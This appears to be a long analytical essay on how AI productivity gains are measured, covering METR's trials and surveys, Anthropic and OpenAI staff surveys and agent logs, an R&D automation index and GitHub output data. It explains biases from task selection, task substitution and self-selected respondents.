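Experience may improve how people work with AI more than which tasks they give it. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), experienced users differ from others mainly in how they plan their first message and how thoroughly they check the results. These habits would increase the speedup on any task they delegate, and a study could mistake that increase for better task choice. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites a finding that people who know more about AI delegate more consistently with their own assessments, but this helps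 only if the assessments are right.

### How mistakes change the average

The example of the researcher with ten four-hour tasks shows how different mistakes affect the average. If she used AI on all ten, her speed uplift would be 0.93x.

| How she chooses | Tasks handed over | Uplift on those tasks | Uplift for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how much AI helps with each task | 4 | 1.78x | 1.21x |
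| Thinks AI is twice as fast as it is | 9 | 1.03x | 1.03x |
| Thinks AI is half as fast as it is | 1 | 4.00x | 1.08x |
| Picks four tasks at random | 4 | 0.93x on average | 0.97x on average |
| Picks the four that AI does worst | 4 | 0.63x | 0.81x |

A researcher who is too optimistic about AI reduces the inflation, because she also hands over tasks where AI helps little or does harm. A researcher who is too cautious increases it, because she hands over only the one task where AI is extremely good. Choosing tasks at random removes the inflation, and choosing the worst tasks reverses it.

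A change in a researcher's confidence alone can therefore look like a change in the AI. If she goes from too cautious to too optimistic, the uplift on the tasks she hands over falls from 4x to 1.03x with the same model, while her uplift for the week barely changes.

Like the over-optimist, the developers in the early-2025 trial ranked tasks fairly well but expected too much from AI. The professionals who kept complex work for themselves may have been closer to the cautious researcher, though their caution may have been justified at the time. Both trials suggest that people's rankings have some value, so the average over handed-over tasks is probably still too high in most cases. But correcting it as though people chose perfectly would usually correct too much for over-optimists and too little for cautious users.

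Which mistake is worse also changes as AI improves. If AI became three times as fast on all ten tasks, the researcher should hand over everything, so over-optimism would not slow her down. If she still thought AI was half as fast as it really was, she would hand over eight tasks and do two by hand. Her uplift would be 3.41x on the eight tasks but only 2.30x for the week, compared with the 2.80x she could have had by handing over all ten.

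## Surveys of workers' own estimates

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they can include the keen users who refused to join METR's late-2025 trial. But respondents have to guess how the work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's early-2025 trial guessed badly even about tasks they had just finished. Survey estimates can also be too high when people judge their time correctly, because respondents may be thinking of tasks that only AI made worth doing, or because the people who gain most may be the most likely to reply.

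### Two right answers to one question

The question "how much faster are you with AI?" has at least two right answers, depending on whether it refers to the tasks workers did before AI or the tasks they do with it. Suppose an engineer splits her day evenly between documents and pull requests, both before and after AI makes her five times as fast at pull requests only. AI speeds up her earlier mix of tasks by 1.67x and her current mix by 3x. Unless the question specifies which tasks to count, two engineers with the same job, tools and judgement could give answers that differ by a factor of almost two.

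People probably find the with-AI list easier to think of because it contains work they remember doing. Someone who built a dashboard last month can imagine spending two weeks building it by hand. For the pre-AI list, they would have to imagine how they would have spent that month without AI, when they would not have built the dashboard.

Asking about output instead of speed doesn't remove the ambiguity. In August 2025, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers answered its *Claude at Work Survey*, which included a question about how Claude affected their productivity. The options ranged from "I get less done than before" to more than 100% more done in the same time. The engineer now finishes four documents and 20 pull requests a day instead of four of each. She gets 200% more done if she counts finished work (the 3x from her with-AI list) and 124% more done if she considers what the work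 is worth (a value uplift of 2.24x), so she would choose the top option either way.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value in its survey of February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

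METR asked one question about speed and three about value, all for around March 2026. The speed question was how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. The first value question was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was about a fraction of the value, and METR worded it so that the answer should be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, so someone who would have needed two months should answer one half.

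The months question addresses task substitution directly. The person who built the dashboard reports how long it would have taken to produce something equally useful, perhaps an hour for a rough chart, instead of the two weeks the dashboard would have taken by hand.

| What METR asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift, March 2026 | 3x |
| Value uplift, March 2026 (three questions) | 1.4x to 2x |
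| Value uplift, March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
| Value uplift, March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

METR expected speed answers to exceed value answers, but it was surprised that the gap was not wider, because it had expected more cases like the academic's website. Task substitution could produce a gap of this size even if everyone answered accurately, since the engineer's 3x speedup on the tasks in her with-AI list corresponds to a value uplift of 2.24x. But some respondents may have thought about speed when METR asked about value, which would make the gap too narrow and the value figures too high.

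The months and fraction questions about value also gave noticeably different results, although METR had meant them to be equivalent. METR expected people to name more copies than months, because splitting one person's job among several people loses time, but the answers didn't clearly show this. The value measures were moderately correlated. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents for impossible or contradictory answers, though only about a third of all respondents had no such problems. The median speed answer of 3x can change depending on how strict this filter is, so it is less reliable than the value figures.

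The median answers to the same question were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The median respondent remembers a rise of 54% over one year and expects 25% over the next. METR notes that 1.3x is close to the 32% speedup that developers in its early-2025 trial thought they were getting. The match suggests that both groups had similar beliefs about AI at the time. It is no evidence that the beliefs were right, because the developers in the trial were actually slower with AI.

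METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who answered 10x or more to at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because what they described did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity or speed, not value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

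None of the seven checks confirmed a tenfold gain in value, which is a reason to distrust very high answers. The checks are weaker evidence about the typical answer. The seven people are 2% of the sample, so the medians would hardly change without them, and the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors.

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. METR suggests that its staff may know about the gap between perceived and real gains and correct for it, or overcorrect. They may also do different work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR weakly favors the first explanation. METR staff may also have been much more likely to reply than the people METR emailed, in which case the group probably includes more people with nothing remarkable to report.

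METR asked people what they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, a check that did not rely on them estimating their own productivity. The median answer was 29% of their salary. A large sacrifice would make sense if AI really doubled the value of their work, but METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 guess each person's salary from their employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. Employers also receive most of the extra value, so an employee may be willing to pay mainly because AI makes work feel easier.

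### Anthropic's study of 132 staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 staff in August 2025. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and got 50% more done. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and got 20% more done.

If "work" means working time and "more done" means doing work that would have taken more hours by hand, staff were 1.71x as fast on the work they did with Claude in 2024 and 1.85x as fast in 2025. Most of the reported improvement would then come from using Claude for more of the job. Similarly, when AI became twice as fast, the researcher with ten tasks gained mostly by handing over more of them, and the average speedup on the tasks she handed over hardly rose.

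The 50% average is rough, because respondents chose from bands 20 points wide and the top band had no upper limit. About 14% of them said they got more than 100% more done. If Anthropic counted each of these answers as exactly 100% and they meant 300%, the average would be 78%.

Anthropic also reported that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Staff mentioned scaling up projects, nice-to-have dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since Claude-assisted work was 59% of their work, the added tasks were about 16% of everything they did.

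The question's wording could make 27% too low as a measure of how much task lists changed. Anthropic counted work as added only if "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". This excludes tasks that a colleague would have done, or that the same person would have done a year later, even though neither would have been on that person's task list for the month without AI. Anthropic also looked for added work in its records of Claude Code use and found that 8.6% of tasks were fixes for minor annoyances. These fixes are only one kind of added work, so the 8.6% neither confirms nor contradicts the 27%.

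A share of this size can greatly inflate workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Suppose a researcher spends 27% of her AI-assisted hours on tasks she would not have done without AI, which it makes ten times as fast, and the rest on tasks she would have done anyway, which it makes twice as fast. All her AI-assisted work would take 4.2 times as long by hand, even though she is only twice as fast on the tasks she would have done anyway. The new tasks would account for 65% of the time by hand.

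Anthropic pointed out that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of work that seemed to slow people down in METR's early-2025 trial, such as work on large, complex code that they know well. It suggested that the trial did not account for skill at delegating, and that this skill might explain why its staff reported gains. But developers in the trial could ignore AI on any issue, so the trial did include part of that skill, though not the choice of which work to take on. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but the survey can't test it, because staff who delegated badly could also believe that they were saving time.

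### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic also surveys staff for its system cards, the reports it publishes on what new models can do and how risky they are.

| System card | People surveyed | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2x, mean 2.52x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130, in a poll on Slack | Geometric mean about 4x |

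The last row compares Mythos Preview with no AI, and Anthropic described the answers as widely spread. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. Extreme answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary average, but it can still be far from the typical answer. If three people say 2x and one says 32x, the geometric mean is 4x and the median is 2x.

A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.52x. On these figures, the reported uplift rose by at least 59% between the two models. But the first survey had only 16 people, and the two groups may have differed in how much they used AI. People who have just got a new model may also think first of the tasks it speeds up, and only later notice the tasks that now hold them back.

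*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains what 4x would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be as happy with its technical staff using current AI as with technical staff who had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55x. If 4x were true, the post's forecast for the automation of coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years.

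Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 4x, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40x, while Redwood Research thinks about 5x would be enough. The survey's accuracy matters much more if Redwood Research is right, because the reported 4x would then be close to the danger level. If Anthropic is right, even a large error in the 4x would make little difference.

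In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Each time Anthropic followed up, the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for the previous model.

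In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of another staff survey. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a survey of how staff used the model as part of its evidence. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and noted that in its own research it had found it hard to get accurate answers to similar questions.

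METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 16 people, one answer can change the result by about six percentage points. METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A survey about uplift could help detect such a speedup, but a survey about whether AI can replace a researcher probably would not. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

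### Correcting for misjudged time

If people overestimate how much time AI saves them, clearer questions about value will not fix the error, because respondents still have to guess how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Correcting their answers using the error from METR's early-2025 trial may not be reliable. In that trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25x as fast, when it actually made them 0.84x as fast.

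This error can be applied to METR's median speed answer of 3x in at least two ways. An uplift of 3x means a time saving of 67%, and subtracting the 39 percentage points by which the developers were wrong leaves a saving of about 28%, or an uplift of 1.38x. Alternatively, the developers' true uplift was about two thirds of what they believed, and two thirds of 3x is 2x. The trial's results don't favor either method, and the trial tested 16 people using tools that are now old.

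METR notes that surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but that the two are hard to compare. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI had become much better at working alone, so part of the gap may be real progress. According to METR, only the early-2025 trial combined a survey and an experiment on the same people with the same measure. Repeating that comparison with current agents would show whether people still misjudge their time as badly, but it would need developers who agree to do some of their work without AI.

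### Who answers

METR found respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's professional contacts and posts on X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR suspects that people who start and finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it a lot or have unusual views. This could raise or lower the average estimate, depending on whether enthusiasts or sceptics are keener to answer, which nobody has measured.

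Suppose METR emailed 1,000 people, of whom 100 are keen users with an uplift of 3x and 900 have an uplift of 1.2x. The average uplift is 1.38x. If eight of the keen users and 12 of the others reply, the response rate is 2% and the average answer is 1.92x, even though everybody answered truthfully. A trial that the keen users refuse to join, as some refused to join METR's late-2025 trial, would find 1.2x for the same population. Recruitment alone could therefore produce the gap between the survey's 1.92x and the trial's 1.2x.

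Using the median avoids some of this bias. Twelve of the 20 replies are 1.2x, so the median reply is 1.2x, the same as the median for all 1,000 people. METR reports medians, so its results should be less sensitive to a few enthusiasts than averages would be. But if the gains were spread evenly between 1x and 3x instead of falling into two groups, a sample with too many keen users would also have too high a median.

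Paying respondents helps reduce selection bias, because people with little interest in AI may still answer for money. METR paid about 70% of its respondents, an average of $200 each.

Anthropic got a better response rate in its 2025 survey. It posted the survey in several Slack channels, which brought in 68 replies, and then messaged 207 people from 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. Because Anthropic chose whom to message, comparing their answers with those from the public posts would give some idea of how much self-selection matters. Anthropic warned that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to answer.

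Anthropic's staff had another reason to give favourable answers. The first question asked for their name, and they were reporting to their employer on its own product. Anthropic recommends anonymous surveys in future, which would be an easy improvement but would not help if staff sincerely overestimate a product they build.

### Why ask people at all

METR defends surveys as flawed but useful, partly because they are cheap. If it paid 70% of 349 people $200 each, the payments totaled about $49,000, compared with perhaps $80,000 for the 57 developers in its late-2025 trial. The cost of a survey doesn't depend on how good the models are, but METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because doing tasks without AI will take more and more extra effort.

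Surveys also cover work that no trial has. METR's trials measured programming tasks that developers could list in advance, while a question about the value of last month's work also includes planning, meetings, reading and deciding what to do next. AI companies can easily survey their own staff, who probably matter most for forecasts of AI speeding up AI research. METR would like to repeat its survey inside the major companies with the same wording, so that differences between their results could not come from different questions.

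Better questions can reduce the inflation from task substitution. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity at the company. A manager can judge the output of a whole team, including people who would never answer a survey about AI. But managers still have to guess what the team would have done without AI, and they may know less than the workers about how long each job takes.

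METR also suggests giving the salary question real consequences by taking away respondents' AI tools for a month with some probability. Respondents would then have a reason to say what the tools are truly worth to them. But people who refuse to work without AI might refuse this survey too, which would recreate the selection problem METR had in its trials.

A biased survey can still set an upper limit. If misjudged time, added tasks and eager respondents all push the answers up, the true value uplift among METR's respondents is probably below the 1.4x to 2x they reported, which would be useful to know for anyone worried about a gain of 4x. This limit does not hold if people have become worse than they realise at working without AI, because they would then underestimate how long the work would have taken.

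METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, which could also show whether uplift is rising. A constant error would not affect the trend, but the error from task substitution grows as AI improves. If the engineer's speed-up on pull requests went from twofold to eightfold, her answers to a speed question about her with-AI list would imply that her uplift had tripled, while her value uplift would only have doubled.

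## Logs of the work given to AI, and how it changes as models improve

AI companies log what their own staff do with coding agents. These logs cover far more tasks than any trial and are collected automatically. But a task enters the log only when someone chooses to give it to an AI, and people keep changing which tasks they give it. Most of the published figures come from research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a few from the wider public.

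### OpenAI's two reports

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have taken. It counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, and left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

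Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a task could count as a success even if a person had corrected the agent along the way. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If 60% of the tasks in that group had counted as successes, agents would have finished fewer than 30% unaided.

The November report instead gives the share of tasks that agents finished with no human intervention.

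| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these figures and September's shouldn't be treated as a single trend. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents.

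The rates vary much more with the kind of work than with its length. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's rates for three broad categories, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two narrower categories. OpenAI's highest and lowest figures cover 1 August to 18 October.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
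|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

With a spread this wide, the average success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents would succeed at 52% of them if half were monitoring and half were inference code. The same agents would succeed at 63% if researchers shifted the mix to 70% monitoring.

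### What the logs leave out

Logs omit tasks that nobody gave to an agent. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A short exchange about which experiment to run next uses few tokens but may determine weeks of work, so the token count could understate how much agents help with planning.

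Attempts that people dropped are probably missing too. If a researcher gives up on an agent after ten minutes and does the work herself, the classifier may find no clear outcome. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome, and the agent succeeded at 32 of those 70. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate is 32% if all the unclear attempts failed and 62% if they all succeeded. People rarely drop an attempt that is going well, so leaving out dropped attempts is more likely to make the reported rate too high than too low.

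Other features of the logs lower the success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam raised OpenAI's numbers to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. A human expert would also have failed at some of those requests.

Errors in estimated task length can also distort success rates, especially for long tasks. Suppose a log contains 900 three-hour tasks, of which the agent completes half, and 100 six-hour tasks, of which it completes 10%. If the classifier puts a tenth of each kind in the wrong group, the six-hour group contains 90 real six-hour tasks and 90 three-hour ones. Its measured success rate is 30%, three times the true rate. The three-hour group's rate barely changes, because only 10 six-hour tasks are put there by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that measures like this are complex to develop and validate.

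The logs also give most weight to the people who use AI most. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at the company's public prices, while one at the 90th percentile used about $23,000. Suppose nine researchers each give an agent ten tasks and it succeeds at 40% of them, while a tenth gives it 100 tasks and it succeeds at 70%. The log shows a success rate of 56%, although the average across the ten researchers is 43%. METR's late-2025 trial probably gave heavy users too little weight, because it lost many of the people keenest on AI.

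### From success rates to time saved

Logs of agent sessions don't include the time people spend reading and correcting the result. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can need substantial human correction. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

To see how this affects uplift, suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining each task to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, she does the task by hand from the beginning.

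| Task length by hand | Success rate | Average time with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 23% | 2.81 hours | 1.07x |
| 3 hours | 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.42x |
| 6 hours | 13% | 5.72 hours | 1.05x |
| 6 hours | 35% | 4.40 hours | 1.36x |

The success rate on three-hour tasks doubles, but her uplift rises by only a third. If explaining and checking took an hour instead, her uplift on those tasks would be 0.91x at the lower success rate and 1.15x at the higher one. These figures are too low if a failed attempt leaves her with something useful, or if one correction can fix it. OpenAI's September figures suggest that this is common on long tasks.

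OpenAI's staff value their agents more than this calculation suggests. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents for three months. A team willing to lose 40% of its people must think that the remaining 60% with agents would do at least as well as the full team without them. If output were proportional to headcount, that would mean an uplift of at least 1.67x per person. The same reasoning gives at least 1.43x for computing power. The choice was hypothetical, and a team short of computing power might lose 40% of its people but much less than 40% of its output.

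### Time saved in Claude conversations

For Anthropic's November 2025 estimate, Claude judged from a chatbot's logs that AI had cut task times by 80%. The logs contained each conversation but not what happened before or after it.

For example, suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes in the chat, an uplift of 5x. If the user then spends 18 minutes checking and fixing the answer elsewhere, the uplift is 2x. If instead the answers need no checking but a fifth of them prove useless, and the user does those tasks by hand, the average time is 24 minutes and the uplift is 2.5x. With both problems, the uplift is 1.43x. The conversations would look the same to Claude in all three cases.

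Claude also had to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. An expert might do the task in half the estimated time, and someone new to it might never finish.

The estimate also applies only to the work that people were bringing to Claude at the time, and that work changes quickly. Anthropic found that between August and November 2025, the ten most common tasks rose from 28% to 32% of traffic from business customers who use its models through their own software. On the Claude website, the share rose from 23% to 24%, but people went back to mostly working through tasks together with Claude, after a period when handing over the whole task was more common. A different mix of work would change the average saving even if Claude stayed the same.

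### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

A company can count the tasks that nobody delegates to AI by starting from all the work its staff do. Anthropic tried this with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and documents. It rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, and AI can do the bulk of it.

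In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5, which would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% must have been at AL3.

The 26% is a share of all the company's measured work, including work people do themselves, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks people gave to agents. The two companies could therefore publish very different numbers even if their agents and staff were identical.

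According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time. This could mean the hours people now spend on a task or the hours they would need without AI. Suppose a team used to spend 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on planning, and AI now leads the coding while people spend five hours supervising it. AI then leads 9% of the work if tasks are weighted by the hours people now spend, and 50% if they are weighted by the hours needed without AI. If the team then doubles the amount of code it produces, the shares rise to 17% and 67%, although the AI is no better than before.

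A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. The objection is strongest if Anthropic measures work by the hours it would take by hand. A large amount of new code that AI makes easy to write would then raise the index, just as it raises speed uplift on the with-AI task list.

A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much the model changed. A task counts as AI-led only when AI can do most of it. If AI went from doing 45% of the work in many tasks to doing 55%, they would all become AI-led at about the same time, and the index would rise sharply after a modest improvement. The index would then barely move as AI went from doing 55% to 90% of the work in those tasks, although this would save people much more time.

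The ratings are another weakness, since Claude produced some of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If Anthropic changes the rating model, part of any trend could come from the new model giving more generous ratings. Written records may also favour AI-led work, because agents leave a trail of messages and documents, while a researcher's thoughts about an experiment on her way home go unrecorded.

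The index can't be turned into an uplift figure either, because most of the work is at AL3, where AI might save a person most of an afternoon or no time. If the AI-led 26% took no human time and AI helped with nothing else, people would be 1.35x as productive, but that leaves out any time saved at AL3.

### How the mix changes as models improve

As models improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the success rate in the logs, and more of their routine work, which raises it.

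Suppose a researcher has 60 tasks a month, of which 20 are routine, 20 are moderately hard and 20 are very hard. She gives a task to an agent when she thinks it has at least a 30% chance of success, and her estimates are accurate. The first model succeeds at 60% of the routine tasks, 20% of the moderately hard ones and 5% of the very hard ones. The rates are 80%, 40% and 10% for the second model and 90%, 60% and 30% for the third.

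| Model | Tasks handed over | Success rate in the log | Success rate if she handed over all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 60% | 28% |
| Second | 40 | 60% | 43% |
| Third | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Third, with 40 extra routine jobs | 100 | 72% | 60% |

In the first three rows, the log shows no progress, while the agent's success on her whole month more than doubles and the number of tasks it completes rises from 12 to 36. In the last row, she has noticed that the agent is good at routine work, so she asks it for 40 extra charts and checks that she would not have done by hand. The success rate rises by 12 points with the same model. The log doesn't measure how much those extra jobs are worth.

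Her 30% threshold would probably change too. If explaining and checking a three-hour task takes her half an hour, an attempt is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-six chance of success. If that time falls to ten minutes, a chance above one in 18 is enough. As agents need less attention, people can sensibly give them more tasks that are likely to fail, so a low success rate may mean that each attempt now takes little of a person's time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% were running at least 16.

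Running many agents can also directly raise the unaided success rate, because people pay less attention to each one. Someone watching a single agent may correct it at the first wrong turn, and the task then no longer counts as unaided. Someone running 16 is more likely to let an agent continue after a wrong turn, and it may recover without help.

OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of the company's Codex agent by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. This doesn't by itself show that people hand over harder work, because a person who makes more requests is also more likely to make at least one long one. If 1% of requests are that long, someone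 who makes five has a 5% chance of including one and someone who makes 50 has a 39% chance, an eightfold rise with no change in the difficulty of a typical request.

The number of active Codex users also grew more than fivefold over the same period, and fastest outside software development, so the study's population changed.

Researchers are also giving AI more routine work. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Attendance at several teams' help sessions has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers now seem to take many of these questions to agents, which answer 72% of them successfully. Each question they ask an agent instead of a colleague adds an easy task to the log.

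A changed mix of tasks probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 23% to 46%. Suppose the two-to-four-hour group contained only routine tasks, with a constant 70% success rate, and hard ones, with a constant 15%. To produce the rise, routine tasks would have had to grow from about 15% of the group to about 56% between March and October. That is a large change for seven months, and researchers were also taking on harder work at the time. Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement on tasks fixed in advance, where users cannot change the mix. Better models therefore probably explain much of the rise, but these logs don't show how much.

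Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give 33 and 41 times those lengths. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

The size of the gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a description of ordinary work, especially since people presumably avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless. The slow growth is weaker evidence, because researchers may respond to each better model by giving it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length. The log would then show slow growth however fast the models improved, as it did for the researcher with 60 tasks.

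### Separating better models from a different mix

The easiest correction is to recalculate the later success rate using the earlier mix of tasks. Suppose that in March half the tasks in a group were routine, with a 40% success rate, and half were hard, with a 10% success rate, so the overall rate was 25%. By October, 80% were routine, and agents succeeded at 50% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, for an overall rate of 44%. With March's mix, October's rate would have been 35%. Better agents account for 10 of the 19 points and the change in mix for the other nine. OpenAI already sorts tasks by kind and by length, so it could publish this adjusted rate. The correction would still miss changes within a category, such as researchers asking for more difficult inference code.

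A company could also hold the tasks constant by saving those from March, with the code as it stood then, and giving them to October's model. But the new model's training data may include the finished solutions, and nobody would be available to answer the agent's questions. A rerun also measures progress only on the work people thought worth delegating in March. Giving October's tasks to March's model would probably show a larger improvement, because people began delegating some of those tasks only once a model could do them. It would be best to publish both results, as a statistician might publish price indexes for both an old and a new basket of goods.

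Random assignment of models would avoid the problem of missing human help. A researcher would write her request, and the software would pick the old or the new model without telling her which. Because she chooses the task before the software picks the model, both models get the same mix of tasks on average. A company would need roughly 400 tasks per model to reliably tell a 46% success rate from a 36% one. If it sent only one request in 20 to the old model, so that researchers lost little time, it would need about 8,000 requests. That is realistic for a large research organisation, and nobody would have to work without AI.

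None of these designs covers the tasks that people keep for themselves. To include them, a company could draw tasks at random from its researchers' weeks, including preparing for meetings and choosing experiments, and give a copy of each to an agent while the researcher does the work as usual. A sample of 100 tasks would measure the agent's success rate to within about ten percentage points. Judging the results would be the expensive part, because experts would have to do it without knowing which were the agent's, and it may take months to learn whether a decision about what to study next was right.

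When a company suddenly withdraws a model, a comparison of the weeks before and after can mix the effect of losing the model with the effect of researchers switching to different tasks. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power its reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) used on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. As researchers moved to other work, the computing power used on other models grew by 17%, making up for about 85% of the loss.

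Outsiders cannot run any of these tests without access to the companies' logs. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and to have them monitor measures such as its automation index. The evaluators could also choose the sample of tasks and mark the results, so that Claude would not be judging itself. The public might still see little of what they find, because their reports could be redacted, as METR's October assessment was.

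## Records of finished work

Logs of agent sessions leave out the work that people did themselves, which finished products also depend on. Even when AI writes the code for a software release, someone has to decide what goes into it, review the code and test it. Researchers can therefore use totals of finished work to check gains measured on tasks given to AI. If AI speeds up those tasks fivefold and a company ships 10% more software, most of the fivefold gain did not reach customers.

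Totals have their own weaknesses. They usually count output per week, so they rise when people work longer hours as well as when people work faster. A count of releases gives a major new version the same weight as a one-line fix. People can also use AI to finish things that nobody needs, which is easier with lines of code than with whole products.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record of each developer's work with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub's AI tools. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

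The researchers could not randomly assign the tools, so they matched each developer who started using one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace, and hidden users in the comparison group would mask part of the effect.

| What the developer produces | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to none |
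|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. On its own, autocomplete, the oldest tool, raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

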